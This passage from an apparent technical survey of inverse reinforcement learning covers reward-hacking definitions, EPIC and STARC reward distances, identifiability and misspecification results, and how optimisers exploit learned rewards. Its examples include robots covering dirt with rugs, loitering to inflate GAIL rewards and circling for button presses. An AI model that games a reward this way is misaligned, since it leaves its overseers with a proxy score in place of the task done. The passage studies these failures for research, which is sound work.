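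This is usually closer to what the user cares about, but it depends on A being available. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes an agent whose learned reward ranks the best option correctly but puts the others in the wrong order. If a change in the environment makes the best option unreachable, the agent goes to the worst remaining one. Similarly, if the bin were too far away for quick deliveries, the robot would choose C over B, and its normalised regret would rise from 0 to 1.

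Another approach compares the optimised policy with a base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The table uses B as the base policy and compares only returns, because the correlation depends on rewards at individual steps. Whether a policy counts as hacking depends heavily on the choice of base. If the base is an expert who follows A, a policy with a true return of 9 counts as hacking, although it is much better than B.

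A third option is to apply the original definition only to a small set of policies, such as those that one training run passes through. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this for models trained against a verifier, which accepts or rejects each answer. The proxy return is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and the true return is the share that are both accepted and correct. If the proxy return rises over some period of training while the true return falls, the policies at the start and end of that period are a hackable pair.

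Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking narrowly. Suppose 50 percent of answers are correct and accepted and 5 percent are wrong and accepted, and these figures later rise to 60 and 15 percent. Wrong answers have grown from 9 to 20 percent of what the verifier accepts, but this isn't reward hacking by their definition because correctness has still improved.

### Distances between reward functions

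One can also compare the recovered reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because reward functions with very different values can rank policies identically. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, and so does **potential shaping**, which picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode these additions cancel, leaving only a term for the starting state, which the policy can't affect.

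Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, while keeping the action's average reward the same, also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by these three kinds of change. They also show that some IRL methods can, in principle, recover a reward that ranks policies as the true one does, provided that the demonstrator behaves as a maximum causal entropy model assumes and the algorithm observes the demonstrator's whole policy.

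Gleave and colleagues introduced the first widely used distance of this kind, called **EPIC** (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has two steps. The first replaces each reward with a standard version that removes potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for a step that starts in state s, with the action and next state drawn from distributions that the user chooses. The last term uses m̄, the average of m over states drawn in the same way. The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Perfectly correlated rewards have distance 0, and exact opposites have distance 1.

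EPIC gives an upper limit on how much true return the best policy under one reward can lose under the other. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance between the rewards, but it also includes a factor K, which is large if the coverage distribution rarely covers transitions that an optimal policy makes. With a uniform distribution, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the cleaning room's 4,050 states and six actions, that is about 98 million, so the limit may be too loose to be useful in practice.

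Coverage matters even without the bound. If A, B and C are options in a single choice with no later steps, the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between their true rewards (10, 6, 0) and their proxy rewards (8, 7, 12). If the coverage distribution weights the options equally, the distance is 0.96, close to a complete reversal. If it includes C only 0.2 percent of the time, the distance falls to about 0.28, although a robot that optimises the proxy still chooses C every time.

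**STARC** metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison), which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed later, remove all three harmless differences. One version, which Skalse and Abate write out, replaces each reward R with the smallest reward, c(R), that differs from it only by potential shaping and by moving reward between outcomes. It then rescales c(R) to length 1, written s(R), and takes half the distance between the results:

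$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| s(R_1) - s(R_2) \|_2$$

In the single-choice example, c(R) subtracts the average return. The true returns become 4.67, 0.67 and −5.33, and the proxy returns become −1, −2 and 3. Rescaling both lists to unit length and halving the distance between them gives 0.96. This result equals the EPIC distance with equal weights because the example has no uncertain outcomes.

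The EPIC distance between reward functions can be badly misleading when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an action has two equally likely results, and two reward functions both add 100 for one result and subtract 100 for the other. These amounts average to zero, so they don't affect which policy is best. But they can dominate the correlation that EPIC is based on, making the two rewards look almost identical even if they disagree completely about everything else. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance can be arbitrarily close to zero for rewards with the maximum possible regret. It can also be above zero for rewards that always rank policies the same way.

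A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Normalised regret is the true return lost by switching to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high, as a share of the largest possible loss. It is at most a constant times the STARC distance, and for some pair of policies it is at least a smaller constant times the distance. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10 percent loss.

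In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. EPIC has the advantage that its definition doesn't involve the transition function, so its bound can cover untried environments, while a STARC distance applies to one transition function at a time.

### Which measure a practical test can estimate

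Full hackability isn't worth estimating, since the theorem already settles the question for almost any imperfect reward. Computing either distance requires the true reward for a broad range of individual transitions. Researchers have this in simulated benchmarks, but Gleave and colleagues note that it is rarely available elsewhere.

Estimates of the distance between two rewards can be rough even when the true reward is known. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues used sampling to estimate a STARC metric in a simulated robot-arm environment with continuous states. A reward that differed from the true one only by potential shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, so they may be good enough for choosing between candidates.

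Normalised regret is the easiest of these to approximate. A researcher trains a policy on the frozen reward and measures its true return. In simulation, the researcher can use the best and worst returns to set the scale. Outside simulation, the demonstrator's performance can serve as a reference, and the researcher needs only some way to score whole episodes, such as counting the deliveries. Checking any set of saved policies for reversals requires the same kind of scoring, and a single clear reversal proves that the reward is hackable.

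Both approaches depend on finding the bad policies. If the search stops at A, the measured regret is 0 even though C exists. Gleave and colleagues point to the opposite error, in which a good reward looks bad because the training algorithm failed to optimise it. Checking Zhou and Li's condition of task alignment, which concerns whether the highest-scoring policies actually do the task, also requires finding those policies.

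### Errors in the model of the environment

People sometimes optimise a reward inside a **world model**, a learned estimate of the transition function, because trial runs in the real environment are slow or dangerous. The model is then a second source of error, alongside the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation of a world model by analogy with hackability. It occurs when, for the same reward, one policy has a higher return than another under the real transitions but a lower return under the model.

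The paper shows that every case of this kind has a counterpart in reward hacking. If π is better in reality and π′ is better in the world model, we can keep the real transitions and define a new reward for each state and action, equal to the visit count of π′ minus that of π. Under the new reward π′ beats π, but under the original it loses, so the two rewards are hackable. The converse does not hold, because if a reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, errors in the transition function cannot change the policies' returns, but a wrong reward can still reverse their ranking.

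Return isn't linear in the transition function, so the argument about flat surfaces doesn't carry over to world models. The proof instead uses how small changes in a policy affect its return under each model. Unless two non-trivial models rank all policies identically, some small change within any open set of policies raises return under one model and lowers it under the other. The same proof covers rewards, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case. Limiting the search to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent exploitation of world models, for the same reason that it doesn't prevent exploitation of rewards.

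For world models, unlike for rewards, there is no general guarantee that a finite set of policies allows a safe but imperfect model. The paper's counterexample has three policies that every possible transition function ranks in the same order, so there are no imperfect rankings and nothing to exploit. It doesn't show that exploitation is unavoidable on finite sets, and the paper leaves open which sets allow a safe imperfect model.

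Restricting the size of the errors is more promising than restricting the policies. The paper proves a limit on how large a reversal can be, given the largest error in the world model's probabilities and the discount factor. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.95 as in the cleaning room, and the world model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability after any action. Then the ranking of two policies cannot reverse with a gap of more than about 3.2 units of return under both models, out of a possible 20. The limit tightens as the discount factor falls, because errors have fewer steps to build up.

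If the learned reward is within 0.01 of the true reward for every state and action, and the discount factor is 0.95, then each policy's return under the learned reward is within 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 of its true return. So if the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the policies' returns differ by at most 0.2 under at least one of the rewards. This guarantee is hard to obtain because the error must be small everywhere, including in states that the demonstrations never reach.

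## What demonstrations leave undetermined

A recovered reward and the true reward are an unhackable pair if they rank all policies in the same order, even if they give some actions different values. IRL can recover such a reward under some conditions. The case for optimising a recovered reward is strongest when these conditions hold, so it matters how closely real problems meet them.

### The best case

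Suppose the algorithm knows the demonstrator's whole policy, meaning the probability of each action in every state. Suppose also that the demonstrator behaves exactly as the behavioural model assumes, and that the reward will be used in the environment where the demonstrator acted. The model can be the maximum causal entropy model or **Boltzmann rationality**, under which the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

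$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that every reward that fits such a demonstrator ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The recovered reward therefore cannot be hacked in that environment.

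The demonstrator's mistakes make this possible. Suppose the options in a single choice are again quick delivery, slow delivery and rugs, with true returns of 10, 6 and 0. With β = 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks them 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 percent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these frequencies, divided by β, equals the difference in return. This difference is about 4 between quick and slow delivery and about 10 between quick delivery and rugs, so the algorithm learns that rugs are much worse than slow delivery. The algorithm can also do better than the demonstrator, because the best policy under the recovered reward always picks quick delivery.

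A perfect demonstrator reveals less about the reward than an imperfect one, because it would always deliver quickly, and a reward that ranks rugs second would explain that just as well. If the algorithm sees every optimal action in every state, it still recovers a reward with the right optimal policies, but the ranking of the other policies is mostly undetermined. A policy search that stops early or can't reach the best policy could then settle on a bad one.

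### What stays free, and why it does no harm

Even in the best case the reward is only **partially identifiable**, meaning that several rewards fit the data however much of it there is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this as a problem only when the rewards that fit would lead to different outcomes in the intended use. For a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator, two kinds of change leave the policy as it was and, as explained earlier, don't affect how policies rank. One is potential shaping, with a number Φ(s) for each state:

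$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The other is redistribution over next states, which keeps each action's average reward the same:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s')$$

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. If the algorithm doesn't know β, it also can't tell R from cR for a positive constant c, because a demonstrator with large rewards and a small β can act the same as one with small rewards and a large β. This ambiguity is also harmless, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are optimal.

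Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write out every reward that fits a maximum causal entropy policy, for rewards that depend on the state and action:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

λ is the weight on the bonus for varied actions, and v(s) is the value of state s to the demonstrator, counting the bonus. Any choice of v gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. In the cleaning room, with its 4,050 states and six actions, the reward has 24,300 unknown values. The policy supplies 20,250 independent numbers, because the six probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 4,050 values free, one per state.

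### A different environment

Suppose an agent starts in the first cell of a five-cell corridor with a goal in the last cell. It has three buttons, "left", "right" and "enter". An episode lasts ten steps, with no discounting. In the corridor, "enter" does nothing, and pressing "right" at the goal keeps the agent there. The expert presses "right" every time, so it reaches the goal on step 4 and stays there.

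The expert scores 7 under a goal reward, which gives 1 for each step that ends at the goal, and 10 under a button reward, which gives 1 for each press of "right". No policy can score higher than the expert under either reward, so both explain the expert's behavior.

Now the agent is on a circular track where "right" moves it one cell around. It can reach the goal only through a side door at the third cell, which opens when the agent presses "enter".

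| Behaviour | Goal reward | Button reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: always press "right" | 7 | 10 |
| Track: circle for ten steps | 0 | 10 |
| Track: go through the door, then stay by pressing "right" | 8 | 9 |

Under the button reward, an agent that goes through the door loses one press, so the best policy circles for the whole episode. If the designer wanted the agent to reach the goal, no policy is worse.

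Demonstrations from a noisy demonstrator would have ruled out the button reward in the corridor. A demonstrator still in the first cell on the last step can't reach the goal, so one that cared only about the goal would press all three buttons equally often, while one that liked pressing "right" would still press it more often than the others.

But noise doesn't guarantee transfer, because shaping and redistribution are harmless only under the discount factor and transition probabilities that the algorithm used. Skalse and Abate illustrate the discounting problem with an environment where an agent can go straight from a start to a finish or stop once on the way. Adding 95 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it has no net effect at a discount factor of 0.95, because the later penalty is worth 95 at the start. At 0.94 the penalty is worth only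 94, so the route through the stop gains 1. Adding 950 and subtracting 1,000 would make the gain 10, and the demonstrations don't limit the size of these changes.

Their example for transition probabilities is a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, an agent that steers right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right, 2 for either diagonal to the right, 1 for moving straight left and −2 for either diagonal to the left. On the slippery floor, both give an average of 1 for steering right, −1 for steering left and 0 for steering up or down, so demonstrations there cannot be used to tell them apart. On a dry floor, where the agent never moves diagonally, it does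 best by steering right under the first reward function and left under the second.

This second problem needs rewards that depend on where the agent lands, but Cao and colleagues' formula shows that rewards on states and actions have a similar one. Let w(s) be the error in the algorithm's choice of v. If the transition probabilities change from P to P′, the recovered reward differs from the true one, apart from harmless shaping, by

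$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P'(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right] w(s')$$

Suppose the change moves 1 percent of the probability from one state to another, and the errors in those two states differ by 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the action's reward is then wrong by 0.095, which may not matter. If the errors differ by 1,000, the reward is wrong by 9.5.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment (a STARC distance of 1, the maximum). The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. These are worst-case results. An algorithm biased toward small rewards won't usually pick an extreme one, but this isn't guaranteed.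 Changing only where episodes start is safe, provided the algorithm was given the policy in every state.

### The wrong model of the demonstrator

People are not Boltzmann-rational. A behavioural model that doesn't match the real demonstrator is **misspecified**. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mismatches each standard model tolerates under two criteria. The strict one requires the recovered reward to rank all policies correctly, and the looser one requires it only to have the correct optimal policies.

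| Model the algorithm assumes | Mismatches tolerated under the strict standard | Mismatches tolerated under the looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on the bonus for varied actions | Some, but they have no simple description |
| Optimal | None | None |

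The Boltzmann model can meet the looser standard even when it ranks some options incorrectly. Suppose a demonstrator delivers quickly 50 percent of the time, lays rugs 30 percent and delivers slowly 20 percent. With β = 0.5, the model infers that rugs are worth about 1.0 less than quick delivery and slow delivery about 1.8 less. It identifies the best option but puts the other two in the wrong order. But a demonstrator who usually takes a slow route out of habit fails even the looser standard, and the model will rank the slow route as best.

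The optimality model tolerates no departure from optimal behavior because it treats whatever the demonstrator does as optimal. If the demonstrator makes one mistake in one state, every reward function that fits the demonstrations must make the mistaken action optimal in that state. Even without mistakes, the strict standard can't be met except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions, because knowing which policies are best doesn't determine how the other policies rank.

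None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2023 Skalse and Abate showed only that such an error may change the best policies, and they presumed that a small error would leave the reward roughly right. In 2024 they proved that, however small the error in either, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one in STARC distance. Two unrelated rewards are typically about 0.5 apart, so the best possible guarantee is no better than for a reward picked at random.

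This is a problem because nobody knows a person's discount factor precisely. Published estimates vary widely, and much behavioural research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate. The discount factor of an artificial demonstrator can also be unknown, since engineers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily and don't always record it.

A small error in the measured action frequencies can also reverse the inferred ranking of two actions. If a demonstrator only slightly prefers one of them, a reward that slightly favours the other would produce nearly the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen under any behavioural model in which small changes to the reward cause small changes to the policy. Requiring the reward to have a minimum size doesn't help, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of shaping. Demonstrators who clearly prefer some actions to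 others are much less exposed to this problem.

These are all worst-case results, where a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, so they don't show how often real algorithms go wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. A better model of the demonstrator is therefore probably worth having, even though it comes without a guarantee.

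### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't learn both the reward and the behavioural model from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would turn it into that behaviour. For example, someone who carefully puts dirt in the bin may want the room clean and be good at cleaning it, or may want it dirty and be consistently wrong about how to achieve that.

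Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, so more observation doesn't determine which reward function the person has. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, since a suitable planner can account for the behaviour there too.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, which they measure by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. They find that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

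- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour;
- a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest.

Given the observed policy, each pair takes only a few extra lines of code. The button reward in the corridor is an example of the second pair, because it rewards the expert for doing what the expert does. Negating the reward in any sensible pair, and having the planner pursue the negative of the reward it receives, also adds almost no code. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

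Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs. The result about simple pairs also depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, a notion that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

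Most IRL methods avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance. Assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational rules out the perfectly incompetent cleaner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. "Roughly rational" is a reasonable assumption for a competent expert doing a narrow task, but it is much less reasonable when inferring what someone wants from life in general, where systematic mistakes are larger and harder to separate from preferences.

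### Too few demonstrations

In practice, algorithms work from recorded episodes rather than the demonstrator's policy. With unlimited episodes from a noisy demonstrator, this makes little difference, because someone who has some chance of taking any action will eventually visit every reachable state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that the only additional ambiguity is in the rewards for unreachable transitions.

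Demonstrations from an optimal expert leave much more undetermined. An honest cleaner never lays a rug, so its episodes contain no room with a covered cell. A reward function could give 1,000 for every step spent in such a room and still fit the demonstrations, as long as the penalty for laying a rug outweighs that reward. But a robot that starts in a room where a rug already covers a cell could collect the reward by leaving the rug there.

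Limited data leave similar gaps when the demonstrator is noisy. Twenty demonstrations of 40 steps record 800 choices, which cover fewer than 20 percent of the cleaning room's 4,050 states even if no state repeats. If the demonstrator lays a rug on each dirty cell independently with a probability of 0.6 percent, all four cells end up covered about once in 800 million episodes. The robot that only covers dirt covers all four in every episode, so its behaviour depends on the reward in states for which there are no data.

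Missing actions are less of a problem in states the demonstrator visits. In the single choice between quick delivery, slow delivery and rugs, 100 demonstrations have a 55 percent chance of including no rugs. A Boltzmann model would then underestimate the return of rugs, which is a safe mistake.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

Demonstrations in a second environment can rule out reward functions that the first leaves possible. For example, one episode on the circular track in which the expert leaves through the side door would rule out the button reward.

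Cao and colleagues show that this can work in general. If a maximum causal entropy demonstrator keeps the same reward, its policies under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine that reward up to an added constant. Each environment has its own unknown values v, one per state, and the formula for the reward must give the same result with both sets. For the cleaning room, this gives 24,300 equations in 8,100 unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward shifts every value in an environment by the same amount and does not change the policy, so the demonstrations can never determine the constant. The constant is harmless unless the agent can influence when the episode ends.

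Demonstrations from two environments aren't always enough to determine the reward, because many of the equations they provide may be redundant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which demonstrations from two experts who share a reward but act in different environments determine that reward up to a constant.

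It helps to choose the environments deliberately. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares the learner to a psychologist who rearranges a maze to find out what a mouse wants. If the learner can present any environment, a small number of them is enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from seeing too little behaviour. If its options are limited, a simple method that chooses environments one at a time provides close to the most information possible from a fixed number of environments. This analysis assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which is a strong assumption for a real animal.

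Comparisons between pieces of behaviour also provide information about the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues consider annotators who choose between two pieces and make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the annotators compare every possible pair of pieces, of any length, their choices determine the reward for every transition that can occur in the training environment. This removes the freedom to shape the reward or redistribute it over next states, but it leaves the reward undetermined for transitions that are possible only in the new environment.

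None of these results covers a demonstrator who makes the same systematic mistake everywhere. Fitting a wrong behavioural model in five environments may produce one reward that is wrong in all of them, or no reward may fit. The second outcome is more useful because it shows that something is wrong with the model.

### Limiting which rewards are possible

Most of the bad examples depend on strange rewards, such as one that gives 950 for making a stop and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. An algorithm that considers only plausible rewards may never encounter them. For example, Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that if the reward function is known to reward only one transition, a wrong discount factor no longer changes the best policies. They also showed that if the true reward has, say, a 95 percent probability of belonging to a restricted set, and the algorithm always picks from that set, any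 guarantee that holds within the set holds overall with 95 percent probability.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state would eliminate the button reward. Defining the reward with a short list of features lets a few demonstrations constrain it in states they never visit. If covering dirt has the same weight in every state, one dirty cell that the expert chooses not to cover is evidence against using rugs in all 4,050 states.

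The restriction must be correct, but a good fit to the demonstrations isn't enough to show that it is. The sensor reading in Osei's room is a simple reward that fits the honest cleaner's final result, but it scores a floor covered in rugs just as highly.

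## Why optimising a recovered reward can go wrong

A reward that fits the demonstrations can still give a high score to something the demonstrator never did. The general argument against optimising such a reward has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An IRL algorithm fits the reward to the states and actions that the expert and the learner visited.
2. Outside those data, little determines the reward's values.
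3. A policy optimiser moves towards high values wherever they are.
4. So the optimiser tends to find the places where the reward is too high.

Each step is roughly right, but how right depends on the method, the type of reward function and the strength of the search.

### How much behaviour the data cover

The argument is strongest for offline IRL, where the algorithm works from a fixed dataset and never acts in the environment. The dataset may cover only states close to the expert's path.

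Algorithms that act in the environment also collect data on their own mistakes. To test whether this helps, *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made the learner take a random action with a small probability at every step. The learner had its own data for training both the discriminator and the policy, and it learned to get back on course. This is good evidence that the reward is informative just off the expert's path. It is weaker evidence that the reward would be informative for a new policy trained from scratch, which starts far from that path.

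Coverage can be even wider. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) trains the discriminator on the learner's behaviour from all stages of training, including its early, poor policies. Algorithms that fully solve for the best policy under each proposed reward have already searched for exploits in the training environment, so the first premise has little force there.

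### What the reward does outside the data

A learned reward can fail to explain the task in situations the data don't cover, and so misguide the agent. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this **reward extrapolation error** in *CLARE*. They attribute it to the partial coverage of the demonstrations and the flexibility of the neural networks that represent the reward. The ambiguity of IRL and the lack of a true reward signal to correct mistakes make it worse.

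A neural network that computes a reward from camera images can fit its training data and still give almost any value to an image unlike those it trained on. A reward built from a short list of features has much less room for this error.

But weakly constrained values aren't necessarily high. If the reward is low outside the data, an optimiser will stay within the data. CLARE tries to learn such a reward. It raises the reward on expert data and on other recorded behaviour estimated to be reliable, and lowers it on whatever the current policy does inside a learned world model. On simulated robots it did considerably better than earlier offline methods, especially with small datasets.

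Yue and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy's return can fall below the expert's:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(T,\hat T)\big] + 2D_{TV}(\hat\rho_\pi, \tilde\rho_E) + 2D_{TV}(\tilde\rho_E, \rho_E)$$

D_TV is the total variation distance, the share of one distribution's probability that would have to move for it to match another. The first term measures the world model's errors in the places the policy visits. The second measures how far the policy's behaviour in that model is from the demonstrations, and the third how far the demonstrations are from the expert's usual behaviour. Returns here are averages per step and lie between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first multiplier is 38, so a world model that misplaces 1 percent of the probability after each action raises the possible loss by up to 0.38.

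The learned reward doesn't appear in this limit. Like Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching bound, the limit applies to a policy that behaves like the expert, whatever reward produced that policy.

### What an optimiser looks for

If the recovered reward is too low for some poor behaviour, the optimiser avoids that behaviour and the error does no harm, but if it is too high, the optimiser moves towards the behaviour. Errors can therefore do harm even if they average out to zero.

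*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the simplest case, a single choice between options whose average rewards are estimated from samples. A poor option with only a few samples can have the highest estimate by luck, even when the data contain many samples of a good one.

The problem grows with the number of options. Suppose one option is worth 10 and its value is known precisely. The others are worth 0, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. With 100 poor options, the highest estimate among them is typically about 7.5, so the optimiser usually still picks the best option. With 10,000, the highest is typically about 11.6, so the optimiser usually picks a poor one.

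Real errors are rarely independent, since similar behaviour gets similar scores, so the effective number of options is smaller than it looks. A real search also doesn't inspect every option. An agent that learns by trial and error can exploit only errors it encounters, so it may never find an isolated one that takes thirty precise moves to reach, but it can easily find a broad one, such as a reward for every covered cell. An agent that plans ahead using a model of the environment might find the isolated error without ever having tried the moves. Whether an error is exploited therefore depends partly on the search, and a stronger optimiser may exploit a reward that a weaker one did not.

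### Rewards that depend on how long an episode lasts

Some exploits don't require any gap in the data. Kostrikov and colleagues found one in GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D). Like the constant reward of 0.69 described earlier, it encourages an agent to prolong an episode, because the agent implicitly receives zero reward after the episode ends.

Suppose a robot can finish its task in 20 steps while behaving very much like the expert, so that the discriminator's output is D = 0.9. It receives a reward of 2.30 per step, or about 46 in total. If it loiters for 200 steps, behaving rather unlike the expert with D = 0.3, it receives only 0.36 per step but about 71 in total. The worse behaviour gets a higher total reward even though the discriminator scores both correctly.

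These totals have no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, finishing earns about 42 and loitering about 31, so the exploit disappears. But discounting doesn't always help, as Kostrikov and colleagues show with an example that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal. A rival policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives these values:

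| Move | D | Reward −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to the goal | 0.67 | 1.10 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the rival's earns 2.44. The detour earns more whenever the discount factor is above about 0.73. If someone froze this reward, a new policy could go back and forth forever and earn about 35. If training continued instead, the discriminator would raise the reward for reaching the goal, because only the expert gets there.

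Another common choice, log D, creates the opposite bias. It is negative at every step, so an agent does best by ending the episode quickly, even by crashing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and argues that a reward that can be positive or negative, such as log D − log(1 − D), overcomes both.

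Kostrikov and colleagues are less optimistic about that reward. Early in training the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner from the expert, so nearly every reward is negative. At D = 0.3 the reward is −0.85 per step, so a robot that can't finish the task gets a total reward of about −169 over 200 steps, but only about −4 if it crashes at step 5. Both papers may be right, because a reward that could eventually favour the right behaviour may still teach the learner to end episodes early before then.

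These biases can also make a bad reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot using an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every input. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, because that task mainly requires staying upright. On two tasks where a robot arm had to act quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, therefore includes two matched tasks, one with a true reward of +1 per step and the other with −1. An algorithm that is merely biased towards long or short episodes will do well on one and badly on the other.

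The remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and stays in, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. In the 20-step example, suppose an episode can last up to 200 steps and the discriminator gives the finished state D = 0.5. The agent then earns 46 plus 180 × 0.69, or about 171, for finishing, against 71 for loitering. With this change, Kostrikov and colleagues' robot arm learned both tasks quickly.

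Fixing the length of every episode is simpler but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) ran GAIL on a simulated lunar lander with episodes that ended only at a time limit. The lander touched down from some starting positions but hovered over the goal from others. Hovering no longer prolonged the episode, but the learned reward also has to be higher for sitting still on the ground than for hovering, and GAIL's apparently wasn't always.

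### Features that merely accompany success

Demonstrations contain many patterns that have nothing to do with why the behaviour is good. In the corridor example, pressing "right" accompanied reaching the goal. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) calls such a correlation **spurious** when optimising a reward that reflects it produces a policy that performs badly after the starting states or the transitions change.

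Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage optimising a learned reward can do. They fitted rewards to comparisons between pairs of behaviours, so their evidence is about a close relative of IRL. In simulation, where the true reward was known, they gave the algorithm 52,326 comparisons and every feature it needed. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

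| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on unseen comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

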